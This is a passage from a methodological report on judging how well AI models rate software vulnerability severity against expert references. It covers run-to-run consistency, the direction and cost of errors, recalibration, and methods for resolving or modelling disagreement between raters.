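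An AI's consistency also determines how much repeat runs can improve its ratings. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1 and an AI's error has a variance of 0.6. If the error is the same on every run, two runs correlate perfectly. If half of the error variance changes from run to run, they correlate at 0.81. In both cases, a single run correlates with the truth at 0.79. Averaging ten runs raises this to 0.87 for the less consistent AI but leaves it at 0.79 for the other. If the team can do repeat runs, error that varies between runs is therefore better than the same amount of error that stays fixed.

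An evaluator can accidentally tilt the comparison by combining ten runs of the AI and setting them against one rating from each expert, because this removes most of the AI's changeable error but none of the experts'. The study should test the AI rating that people will actually receive. If a team will run the model once per flaw, the study should use single runs and average the agreement over them. If the team will combine five runs, the study can do so too, and it should report the result beside those of a single expert and of a panel the size the team could otherwise afford.

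## Finding the direction and the cost of the AI's errors

Kappa stays the same if the two raters swap places, so it can't show a security team whether an AI's ratings run higher or lower than the experts'. In Anthropic's table, Claude called 302 findings critical and the security firms called 189 critical, so Claude's ratings create urgent work that the firms think unnecessary. If the ratings were swapped, Claude would put 132 flaws that the firms call critical in a lower band. Kappa would still be 0.78, and exact agreement, the weighted kappas, the intraclass correlation and ordinal alpha wouldn't change either.

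### Which way the ratings differ

The simplest measure of an error's direction is the signed band difference, the number of bands the AI's rating is above or below the reference rating.

| Claude's band compared with the firm's | Findings |
|---|---|
| 3 higher | 14 |
| 2 higher | 20 |
| 1 higher | 135 |
| Same | 1,643 |
| 1 lower | 51 |
| 2 lower | 2 |
| 3 lower | 3 |

Claude rated 169 findings (9.0%) higher than the firm did and 56 (3.0%) lower. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would almost never happen. The counts are more useful than the average difference of 0.08 of a band, which is small because most ratings match and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

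The firms lowered 132 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 44%. Some of that would happen even if Claude had no tendency to rate high, because a wrong critical rating can only be too high, just as a wrong low rating can only be too low. The evaluator therefore needs both precision and recall for each band. Precision is the share of findings the AI placed in a band that have the same rating in the reference. Recall is the share of findings with that rating in the reference that the AI also placed in the band.

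| Band | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 56% (170 of 302) | 90% (170 of 189) |
| High | 96% (1,079 of 1,128) | 88% (1,079 of 1,222) |
| Medium | 91% (367 of 404) | 91% (367 of 402) |
| Low | 79% (27 of 34) | 49% (27 of 55) |

Claude missed few of the flaws that the firms rated critical, but the firms did not confirm almost half of its critical ratings. Claude also gave higher ratings to 28 of the 55 findings that the firms rated low, and it rated 26 of those high or critical.

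The recall figures are much less certain than the precision figures. Reviewers can estimate precision for critical by checking only the findings that Claude called critical, but to estimate recall they also have to look for critical flaws among the findings it rated lower. By May they had apparently checked very few of the 16,817 medium and low findings. If one in 200 of those deserved to be critical, Claude had rated about 84 critical flaws medium or low, compared with five in the table. The table probably understates over-rating too, because of the 436 or more missing findings described earlier.

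"Over-rated" here means only that the AI's rating was higher than the firm's. Anthropic points out that the firms know each project's own rules, so some of the 169 may be reasonable ratings of the code considered alone.

### What the errors do to a repair queue

A difference between two bands matters most when the organisation treats them differently. The evaluator can count the errors that cross each boundary where the organisation's response changes.

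| Line | Only Claude rated it at or above the line | Only the firm did |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 132 | 19 |
| High | 57 | 38 |
| Medium | 28 | 7 |

Claude's tendency to over-rate is strong at the critical line and fairly weak at the high line. Anthropic's disclosure targets for 2027 depend only on the high line, so just 95 of the 225 disagreements would change the publication date. Claude's band would move publication 15 days earlier for 57 findings and 15 days later for 38.

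Claude's errors matter more to an organisation that fixes all its critical flaws first. A team might fix all 1,868 flaws at ten a day, band by band, and in random order within each band. If it follows the firms' bands, it fixes the 189 flaws they rated critical in 19 days, and these wait nine or ten days on average. If it follows Claude's bands, the same flaws wait about 25 days on average. A third of the extra waiting falls on the 170 flaws that both sides call critical, because Claude also put 132 others in that band. The other two-thirds falls on the 19 flaws that Claude rated below critical. Three of these are in Claude's low band, which the team would reach after about six months.

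So the 19 under-ratings at the critical line delay the firms' critical flaws more than the 132 over-ratings do. The table of ratings can't show whether the under-ratings also cost more, because that depends on what happens during the wait and how much an unnecessary emergency costs.

### Choosing the costs before seeing the ratings

A cost table gives each kind of error a number. With four bands there are 12 kinds of error, and unlike the usual weights in weighted kappa, the costs can differ by direction. The unit can be anything the organisation can estimate, such as hours of work, and an error between two bands that lead to the same action can have a cost of zero. The evaluator should set the costs before seeing the results, preferably with the people who will do the repairs, because afterwards it is too easy to find costs that make a favoured system look good.

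Suppose a volunteer project finds unnecessary emergency releases very disruptive, so it assigns a cost of 2 for each band too high and 1 for each band too low. A payment company worries more about attacks and assigns 1 for each band too high and 5 for each band too low. (Charging per band treats the steps as equal, which a full table of 12 costs would not have to do.)

| Ratings | Cost to the volunteer project | Cost to the payment company |
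|---|---|---|
| Claude's | 498 | 537 |
| Claude's, with every critical changed to high | 404 | 1,255 |
| Claude's and the firms' swapped | 345 | 1,149 |

The first and last rows have the same kappa, but the swapped ratings cost the volunteer project 31% less than the real ones and the payment company more than twice as much.

In the middle row, changing every critical rating to high reduces exact agreement from 88.0% to 84.7% but lowers the volunteer project's cost by about a fifth. The change brings 132 ratings one band closer to the firm's and moves 170 one band farther away. It therefore lowers the total cost only if each band too high costs more than 170/132 = 1.29 times as much as each band too low.

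### Why models over-rate bug bounty reports

The study by Feng and colleagues, cited earlier for its example of shared error, set out to measure the direction of AI errors. They collected 4,281 public reports from Huntr and HackerOne, where outside researchers report flaws for a reward, and tested the eight models on 240 of the Huntr reports. Each model received up to four kinds of prompt, with a worked example, instructions to reason step by step, both or neither, which made 30 set-ups in all.

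The best set-ups put 49.58% of the reports in the right band. Always answering "medium" would have scored 39.17%, and a simple classifier based on word counts got 42.92%. Because the test is small, each figure could be off by about six points. Training four of the smaller models on other reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the test reports, so that figure is probably too high.

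In every set-up, the model scored at least 45.4% of the reports above the agreed score, and in the worst set-up it did so for 91.0%. These percentages count any excess, so some of the errors are tiny. But depending on the set-up, 5.0% to 41.6% of ratings were two or more bands away from the agreed one. In one set-up, 47.9% of scores were too low, so about as many must have been too low as too high.

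The errors also varied by severity band. When the prompt contained a worked example, the models put between 75 and 123 reports in the high band, where 77 belonged. They put at most ten in the low band, where 25 belonged, and at most one of those was correct. They rated between 2 and 46 reports critical, where 43 belonged, so some models hardly used the top band. Feng and colleagues suggest that a low score is hard to justify from a report. One plausible attack is enough for a high score, but a low score requires some reason to think that no worse attack exists.

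To find the causes, they read the models' explanations for four reports and identified three places where the models did not apply a boundary that CVSS defines.

**Possible and demonstrated damage.** In one report, an attacker could overwrite files on a server, and the researcher added that this might let the attacker plant login keys or a backdoor. The agreed vector has no loss of confidentiality because the flaw discloses no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated that loss as high. For a flaw that lets anyone on the network alter files without an account, this one change raises the score from 7.5 (high) to 9.1 (critical).

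The CVSS specification illustrates Scope with a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Scope is Unchanged because Word and the files come under the same security authority. All eight models answered Changed, apparently because the damage was so extensive that it seemed to reach beyond Word.

**Missing information and the worst case.** A report may leave out whether a vulnerable function can receive data from the network. The models often noted that a report was incomplete and then scored it higher. This is less clearly a mistake than the other two, because under FIRST's user guide, scorers should assume a reasonable worst case for flaws in software libraries.

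All three raise the score, but the researchers derived them from four reports and did not count how often each occurred in the other 236, so nobody knows which causes the most over-rating.

### Whether newer models make the same errors

The eight models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were old by the time the paper appeared in October 2026. Feng and colleagues argue that accuracy did not rise with capability among them, but this is weak evidence about models released a year or more later. They also tried two 2026 models on four reports. Claude Haiku 5.5 had no tools, while Claude Opus 5.5 could run Python and consult the CVSS specification.

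Opus calculated every score correctly. A current frontier model also got the Word question right, though it may have remembered the answer, since the example is in the specification. But Opus treated possible damage as demonstrated. One report described a website that let users change an account's email address without entering the password. Opus scored the flaw 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the researcher had never claimed. After a model rewrote the report to separate what the researcher had shown from what the researcher claimed, Opus scored the flaw 4.2.

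Opus may have been right to worry about a takeover, but the published scores don't settle the matter, because Huntr lists 8.1 for this flaw and the NVD lists 3.5. Both of Opus's scores are too low compared with Huntr's and too high compared with the NVD's. Huntr and the NVD gave different scores for three of the four reports, with the NVD lower on two and higher on one. An evaluator who reports that an AI over-rates flaws should always name the source of the reference scores.

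Other tests of 2026 models are less detailed. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, describes an early trial of Claude Mythos Preview at XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests. The testers found that the model tended to overstate the practical relevance of its findings, but that it could also be too literal and conservative, sometimes rejecting real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that Mythos had reported one low-severity bug in curl, several false positives and an issue the project considered insignificant. Neither source gives counts by severity band, so Anthropic's table, despite the selection problems already described, remains the best evidence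 on the direction of a frontier model's errors.

Some evidence suggests that a strong model's pessimistic ratings can be justified. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had access to Mythos, saw it combine low-severity bugs into high-severity attacks. A high rating is better supported if the model can carry out the combined attack than if it only describes one. The evaluator could ask the AI to demonstrate the attack and then score it separately from the individual bugs.

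### Other texts, other directions

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on over 31,000 publicly registered flaws, giving them only the short public descriptions. GPT-5 did best, matching 79% of the individual published CVSS judgments, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common answer. Its advantage over that baseline was 28 points on Availability (68% against 40%) but less than one point on Attack Complexity (84.7% against 83.9%).

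The models also made many of the same errors. All six gave the wrong answer on Availability for 28.7% of the flaws. Combining their answers raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%, which suggests that the errors often came from the description or the reference score. The study treated the scores in the CVE List as correct, but many of these come from the organisations that registered the flaws, which have their own scoring habits. It measured accuracy on each judgment but did not report whether the resulting scores were too high or too low.

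*Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) is the better source on the direction of errors when an AI rates short descriptions. It compared ratings from Phi-3.5-mini, a model small enough to train on a laptop chip, with the NVD's scores. Without fine-tuning, the model rated 62.4% of a sample of 2,000 flaws critical, compared with the NVD's 13.3%. It rated only nine medium, although the NVD put nearly half in that band. Its severity band matched the NVD's for 20.8% of the flaws.

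They then trained the model on flaws from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. Training on thousands of the NVD's own ratings reduced the over-rating but did not remove it. The trained model got 69.9% of the bands right, but its scores were still 0.33 points too high on average, and it rated 7,568 flaws critical, compared with the NVD's 4,800. It found 77% of the NVD's critical flaws, but fewer than half of its critical ratings were correct. It identified only 11% of the low flaws, which made up less than 2% of its training data.

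AI models don't always rate too high. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, asked 50 security and IT professionals to rate the risk posed by a fictional business partner. The partner had answered 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security practices such as keeping an inventory of devices. Five models, including ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the same answers from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk).

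The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the professionals' averaged 3.60, a gap of 1.66 points. The models' average was lower on all 18 questions. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.81, so the models and professionals broadly agreed about which answers were the most worrying, but the correlation alone would not have shown the gap.

The models rated risk lower than the professionals did. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the company was fictional, so there is no true level of risk to compare the ratings with. The professionals also disagreed with each other, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.44. The 32 senior and specialist participants averaged 3.87, and the other 18 averaged 3.12. ChatGPT 5, at 2.92, was clearly below the senior and specialist group but not distinguishable from the rest.

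| Study | What the AI rated | Reference | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Reports by researchers seeking rewards | Score agreed by researcher and vendor | Mostly too high |
| Dixit and colleagues, before training | Short public descriptions | NVD | Far too high |
| Dixit and colleagues, after training | Short public descriptions | NVD | Slightly too high |
| Pinto and colleagues | A partner's account of its own security | Average of 50 professionals | Too low |
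| Anthropic | Flaws that Claude had found in source code | Six security firms | Higher three times as often as lower |

The wording of the texts may explain part of the difference. Bug bounty researchers usually earn more for worse flaws, so their reports emphasise the damage. Pinto and colleagues wrote the partner's answers to be mostly reassuring, as such answers usually are. In both studies, the models' ratings leaned the way the researcher or partner would have wanted. Wording can't explain all of the difference, because the untrained Phi model also over-rated plain descriptions. Nobody has tested the effect of wording directly, but an evaluator could do so by giving an AI the same facts in alarming, neutral and reassuring wording and comparing the bands it assigns.

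### Repairs

The easiest fix is to have the AI give only the eight CVSS judgments and to calculate the score from them with the formula. The score that the untrained Phi model wrote matched its own judgments for only 3.4% of flaws, and its severity band matched its own score for only 37.0%. Calculating the score from the judgments raised its band accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%. But the average error in the score grew from 1.58 to 2.08 points, because many of the judgments were wrong and the formula carried those errors into the score. Calculation removes only arithmetic mistakes, so it should help a model like Opus 5.5 very little.

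Calculating the band from predicted judgments can also change the balance between missed flaws and false alarms. A word-count classifier that Dixit and colleagues also tested found 50.7% of the critical flaws when it predicted the band directly. When it predicted the judgments and the formula calculated the band, it found 73.3%, but its precision fell from 52.1% to 45.4%. By these figures, it found about 1,100 more critical flaws and wrongly called about 2,000 more flaws critical. The change is worthwhile only if missing a critical flaw is at least about twice as bad as a false alarm.

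A second repair is to let the AI mark a judgment as undetermined when the report lacks the facts to decide it. Suppose a flaw gives an attacker complete control of a program without an account or anyone's help, but the report doesn't make clear whether the attack works over the network. The score is 9.8 if it does and 8.4 if the attacker needs local access. The tool can rate the flaw "high or critical" and pass that one question to a person. In the four-report trial, both Claude models marked Attack Vector and Privileges Required as undetermined for all three flaws in software libraries.

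The option to mark a judgment undetermined needs its own penalty, because an AI that always chose it would make no errors. With Feng and colleagues' rewritten reports, which listed the facts missing for each judgment, Haiku marked 26 of 32 judgments undetermined, up from 10 with the original reports. An evaluator should report how often the AI declines to answer alongside its accuracy when it does answer. Feng and colleagues also suggest sending any high or critical rating to a person if it depends on a chain of consequences, a change of Scope or missing information.

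Different systems may suit different judgments. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models did better on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity, while conventional classifiers did better on the three impact judgments.

The evaluator can also recalibrate the bands without changing the AI, by comparing its bands with reference ratings on a sample and replacing each one with whichever band has the lowest expected cost. The volunteer project would read Claude's "critical" as high. The payment company would keep "critical" and read "low" as medium, though the change to "low" saves only 8 of the 537 cost units and depends on three findings.

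Recalibration treats every finding in a band alike, so it can't separate the 170 critical ratings that the firms confirmed from the 132 they lowered. An AI with more information about the project might be able to. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a tool that summarizes what a system does and what it trusts, lets users correct the summary, and learns from their changes to findings' ratings. OpenAI says it has reduced the rate of findings with over-reported severity by more than 90%. It gives no matching figure for under-rated findings, and a tool could achieve the same reduction by rating everything lower.

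A correction fitted to one set of reference ratings can fail on another. The firms confirmed 56% of Claude's critical ratings, so if overrating and underrating are equally harmful, Claude's "critical" should stay critical. In Echo's count of 27 published flaws, the maintainers and independent scorers confirmed only one of Claude's eight critical ratings, which would favour changing "critical" to "high". Corrections fitted to the NVD and to Huntr would also move the ratings of some flaws in opposite directions.

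The same correction can fail even if the reference raters and the AI keep rating the same way. In Anthropic's table, the firms rated about 10% of the findings critical. Claude called 90% of those critical, along with 8% of the others. If only 2% of the flaws in another set of software were critical, the same rates would make Claude's critical ratings correct 19% of the time instead of 56%. A rule that worked on the first set would then have the team investigate many more false alarms.

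The reference ratings may also be wrong, in which case recalibration would teach the AI's users to repeat those errors. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined the answer keys of eight cybersecurity tests, some of which include vulnerability scoring. They used an automated search to check 998 answers that most of the AI models had disputed. It judged 65.4% of those answers right, so the models were usually mistaken when they disputed the key, but it judged 23.8% wrong.

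An evaluator who recalibrates should fit the correction on one sample and test it on another, keeping the error costs unchanged. They also need a new sample whenever the model, the kind of software or the reference raters change, because any of these changes can alter how often the ratings in each band are right.

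## Deciding when expert disagreement is error and when it is information

An evaluator has to know the right band to say that an AI rated a flaw too high. Suppose five experts rate one flaw low, low, high, critical and critical. The two who said low may have missed a line in the report, in which case the flaw has a right band and a more careful look will find it. But they may instead run the software on isolated test machines, while the two who said critical run it on public servers. Then all the experts could be right, and an evaluator who settled on one label would mark the AI wrong for agreeing with some of them.

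Plank (2022, *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*) uses "human label variation" for differences that remain when people give their best judgment and more than one answer is plausible. Plank avoids calling these differences "disagreement", because that implies the views can't all hold, and keeps "error" for things such as slips of attention. An evaluator needs to find out which of the two caused a difference before acting on it, because slips call for correction and plausible variation is worth keeping.

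### Sorting the disagreements

Ratings alone don't show why people differ, so the raters have to give reasons. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset that shows one way to collect and check those reasons. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Each of them then reviewed all 1,933 explanations and judged whether each label and its explanation were valid.

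For severity ratings, the raters would first work independently, recording their CVSS judgments and the facts they assumed. The evaluator would then take each disputed flaw through four steps.

1. Look for slips. Show the raters their own rating and reason again, without anybody else's, and ask whether they stand by it. Someone who misread the report or ticked the wrong box can correct the rating.
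2. Look for missing facts. List what each rater assumed, find out which assumptions are true, give everyone the same list and collect new ratings. If the ratings now match, the remedy is a fuller description, which the AI should receive too.
3. Look for unclear rules. If the raters accept the same facts but answer a CVSS question differently, ask which rule they applied. Whoever maintains the scale chooses one reading and writes it down, and the evaluator applies it to every flaw it affects.
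4. Keep what is left. Raters who accept the same facts and rules and still differ are probably thinking of different situations or weighing the harms differently. Each group gets its own reference rating, with a note of whom it applies to.

The order keeps the evaluator from mistaking a factual dispute for a difference in values. One rater may call a crash low because she thinks brief outages are tolerable, and another because he believes the service restarts by itself. Their ratings match, but only his will change when he learns that the service doesn't restart by itself.

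Step 4 is the weak point of the procedure because it collects whatever the earlier steps missed, including undetected carelessness. Repeat ratings can test for this. If raters contradict their own earlier ratings about as often as they contradict each other, there is no stable difference of view to preserve. When Wunder and colleagues followed up with CVSS users after nine months, the users changed 43% of their severity bands, so disagreement over contentious flaws could well fail this test.

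Some flaws that raters agree on should go through the same steps, because raters can agree without having the facts. The NVD, SUSE and the US agency CISA made identical judgments about Dirty Pipe, a flaw in Linux, and two analysts who had carried out the attack agreed with them. But the analysts told Zhang and colleagues that the description didn't contain enough information to decide Attack Complexity. The three organisations may have had other information, copied one another or made the same guess.

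### What sorting found in two sets of medical judgments

Moll and colleagues sorted disagreements between doctors when they built the reference answers for their study of myeloma, a blood cancer. Four oncologists shared 500 questions about patients' files, with two answering each. The two agreed on 326 and both declined to answer 29. A senior haematologist reviewed the other 145, settling 143 and leaving two unresolved.

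| Why the haematologist had to settle the question | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both answers meant the same thing | 56 |
| One doctor made a slip that would not change a decision | 52 |
| The answers would lead to different treatment | 12 |
| The question or the record was ambiguous | 10 |
| Only one doctor answered | 8 |
| Both were right, at different levels of detail | 5 |

In 61 of the 143 cases, the doctors did not disagree about the patient, and a stricter answer format would have removed most of the apparent dispute. Severity bands already have a fixed format, so slips, missing facts and real differences should make up a larger share of disputes about them.

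The haematologist also examined the 115 questions on which the AI's answer differed from the reference. In 39 of them both answers were defensible from the record, and in 11 the AI was right and the reference was wrong. So 50 of the 115 differences were not mistakes by the AI, although all of them had lowered its score. Of the rest, 57 were outright errors, six were partly correct answers and two were technical failures. The AI made errors about as often as the doctors had disagreed in substance (12.2% of questions against 13.6%), but 33 of its 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the doctors' 64 disagreements.

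These figures depend heavily on one haematologist, who drafted the questions, settled the disputes alone and judged the AI's errors without formal blinding, although a second doctor who sorted a sample mostly agreed. The review also covered only cases where the AI departed from the reference, so it would have missed any mistake they shared.

In a much larger study, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to trace disagreement to its sources statistically. They used part of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions, in which 186 physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgments on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion, and split on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the judgments into three parts.

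| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means few physicians were generally stricter or more lenient than their colleagues. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven physicians they had identified as outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% remainder includes differences between good and bad answers that both physicians recognised, although Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as noise in how physicians respond to particular cases. Their calculation had no term for how good each answer was. Two physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases, which for yes-or-no judgments implies a variance of 0.11 within cases, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 60% of the variance, and over 20 of the 81.8 percentage points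 are differences between answers on which the physicians agreed.

Most of the information about the cases, including medical specialty, conversation topic and the wording of the criterion, did little to explain the disagreement. A model using features such as answer length distinguished disputed from undisputed cases with an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model using numerical summaries of the full text scored 0.49.

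Missing information made a difference. For 8,526 cases, physicians separately recorded whether the conversation left something uncertain and whether more information could have resolved it.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

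Gaps in the information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical ambiguity left them almost unchanged (1.01, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.25). Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer was suitably cautious even when medicine has no settled view. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. That figure is low because physicians agreed on most cases in every category, so the category hardly helps predict whether they will disagree on a single case. But the effect is larger than 3% makes it sound. If filling the gaps had cut the disagreement rate in those cases from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 disagreements in this table would have disappeared.

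The study cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement reflects stable differences of judgment. No physician judged the same case twice, so a considered difference of opinion and a passing lapse look the same in the data. In 94.1% of the cases, only two physicians gave a judgment, so a disagreement is usually one vote against one. The judgments were also yes-or-no, and disagreement over severity bands may follow a different pattern. The finding about missing information still supports checking for it early in the procedure.

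### Making one label from several ratings

Many uses need a single final band, but the usual methods of combining ratings give different answers for the five ratings low, low, high, critical and critical.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Tie between low and critical |
| Median | High |
| Average, with bands numbered 1 to 4 | 2.6, between medium and high |
| Average, with the midpoints of the CVSS bands | 6.2, which is medium |
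| Discussion | Whatever the group settles on |

The median is usually the best of these for ordered bands. It doesn't depend on how the bands are numbered, and it minimises the total number of bands between the label and the ratings. Here that total is 6 for high, 7 for medium or critical, and 8 for low. But only one of the five raters chose high. A median makes sense if all five were aiming at the same band and missed in different directions. If two were thinking of isolated machines and two of public servers, high may be wrong for both situations. The average with CVSS midpoints is odder still because it gives medium, which nobody chose.

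An organisation that has to act on the five ratings may not want the median either. The volunteer project assigned a penalty of 2 to each band too high and 1 to each band too low, while the payment company assigned 1 and 5. If each rating is equally likely to be correct, the total penalties are as follows.

| Label | Cost to the volunteer project | Cost to the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 40 |
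| Medium | 9 | 27 |
| High | 10 | 14 |
| Critical | 14 | 7 |

The volunteer project should treat the flaw as low and the payment company should treat it as critical. Neither could work this out from the combined label "high", so anyone who publishes a combined label should also publish the separate ratings.

Discussion can bring out a fact that only one rater knew, which no formula can do, but it is hard to repeat. The radiologists in the study by Baltay and colleagues had no fixed rule for resolving disputes, and they gave different final grades to some images with identical initial grades. A single senior adjudicator, as in the myeloma study, is more consistent, but the reference then reflects that person's habits. In both designs, the evaluator should have a different person or group settle a sample of the cases again.

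Forcing a doubtful item into one category can also determine whether the AI's errors seem to be mostly false alarms or missed cases. When Baltay and colleagues counted as healthy the X-rays that their panel had found doubtful, students accepted 354 wrong answers from the AI, of which 247 were false alarms. When they analyzed the same student decisions with those X-rays counted as diseased, there were 533 accepted wrong answers, all of them missed cases.

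### Inferring a hidden band

Votes, medians and averages count every rater equally. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, object that raters differ in expertise and items differ in difficulty. Statistical models can estimate each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves. The best-known model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who studied errors in patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable.

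The method gives each rater a table of habits, called a confusion matrix, which records how often the rater gives each band to flaws whose true band is low, to those whose true band is medium, and so on. Nobody knows the true bands, so the calculation goes back and forth between guessing them and estimating the habits:

1. Start with the votes. If three of four raters say critical, give the flaw a 75% probability of being critical.
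2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and work out each rater's habits and the share of all flaws in each band.
3. Use the habits to calculate new probabilities for every flaw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of a band is proportional to

share of all flaws in that band × the chance that each rater, given that band, would have said what they said

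with one chance for every rater, all multiplied together. Suppose raters A and B rated our flaw low, C rated it high, and D and E rated it critical. Suppose also that earlier rounds have shown that A and B tend to underrate flaws and that D and E tend to overrate them.

| If the true band is | Share of all flaws | A says low (same for B) | C says high | D says critical (same for E) | Resulting probability |
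|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| High | 30% | 10% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Critical | 10% | 5% | 20% | 90% | 5% |

For example, the product for high is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.000525, which is 60% of the total for the four bands. The result is high again, but now with a stated uncertainty that includes a one-in-three chance of medium, which nobody chose.

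The method can get useful information even from a biased rater. Once the model has learned that someone always rates one band too high, that person's ratings are as informative as those of someone who is always right. A rater who picks bands at random, regardless of the flaw being rated, has no effect on the probabilities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that the method outperforms majority voting when the raters' error patterns differ.

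The method needs many ratings, though. With four bands, it has to estimate 12 separate habits for each rater, and the estimates for rare bands depend on few items. *DAiSEE* (2016) used the method to label video clips on a four-level scale. Only 61 of 9,068 clips were labelled as very low engagement, so the estimates of how raters treat such clips rest on at most 61 examples.

Dawid and Skene's model also does not use the order of the bands. Lakshminarayanan and Teh's model places each item's true value on a continuous line. A rater's impression is that value plus random error, which is smaller for expert raters and larger for difficult items. Fixed cut-offs then turn the impression into a band. The model also allows for raters who sometimes answer without looking. On two sets of ratings of how relevant web pages were to searches, it matched or outperformed the existing methods. But all raters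 share the same cut-offs, so it cannot directly represent a careful rater who is stricter than the others.

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, does represent strictness. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to people and to language models that scored written summaries. Adapted to a single severity rating, it is

ln(chance of the next band up / chance of this band) = severity of the flaw − strictness of the rater − threshold between the two bands

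Strictness here means reluctance to use the higher bands. Suppose a flaw's severity is 1 and the thresholds are −1, 0.5 and 2. A rater with strictness 0 has a 49% chance of rating it high and a 29% chance of rating it medium. A rater with strictness 1 has a 29% chance of rating it high and a 49% chance of rating it medium. The two raters will often choose different bands even though they see the flaw in the same way.

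Estimating judges' strictness can make comparisons fairer. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that it stops a system from outranking another only because its judge was more lenient. The thresholds between ratings also need not be evenly spaced. Averaging the raw scores assumes that they are, and more data doesn't fix the resulting errors. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that strictness varied among nine language models and that, across a wider set, more capable models tended to be stricter (a correlation of 0.52).

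*Rating the Raters* also found that some items had thresholds out of order, so one of the levels is never the most likely rating, however mild or extreme the case. Agreement statistics do not detect this problem. For example, the language models' ratings on one such item, violence, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. Merging neighbouring levels may repair such a scale.

The model can tell whether a low rating reflects a strict rater or a mild flaw only if raters have rated some of the same items or items were assigned to raters at random. In Anthropic's data, only Claude's ratings link the security firms, so comparing the firms' strictness would require assuming that Claude rates every firm's share of the software in the same way. A single strictness figure per rater also can't describe CVSS scorers who apply one rule differently from their colleagues but otherwise agree with them. And if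 strictness accounts for as little of the variation as it did in HealthBench, correcting for it will change few labels.

### What shared errors do to these models

As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. The ordinal models make a similar assumption. If the errors are not independent, the calculation can give too much weight to the wrong raters.

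Suppose four people rate 100 flaws, of which 20 are critical and 80 medium. The public reports exaggerate the damage from 30 of the medium flaws. Raters A, B and C rely on the reports and rate these 30 critical. Rater D tests every attack and rates all 100 flaws correctly. The votes give the 30 flaws a 75% probability of being critical, and one round of the calculation raises this to over 99%. In the final estimates, A, B and C make no errors, and D misses 30 of 50 critical flaws.

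Restarting the calculation from other guesses would not help. If A, B and C had each made independent errors on 30 of the 80 medium flaws, all three would have been wrong together on about 5% of those flaws, not 37.5%. Assuming independence therefore makes it much more likely that the 30 flaws really are critical. A majority vote gets the same 30 wrong but, unlike the calculation, doesn't then discount D's ratings of other flaws. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) makes the general point that estimators of this kind break down when raters share errors.

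Using several AI models as raters doesn't help if they overrate the same kinds of report, as the models that Feng and colleagues tested did. Information from outside the panel does help. The evaluator could treat the bands of a few dozen tested flaws as known, and estimate the rating habits of A, B and C partly against those.

### Scoring the spread itself

Other researchers don't want a single label at all. Plank distinguishes researchers who resolve variation, by combining ratings or dropping items with low agreement, from those who embrace it, by training and testing AI on the full set of ratings. Plank argues that a single label hides plausible answers and that dropping disputed items wastes data, and cites a study of inferences between sentences that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its items. But according to Plank, much of the research on learning from varied labels was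 still testing its models against single labels.

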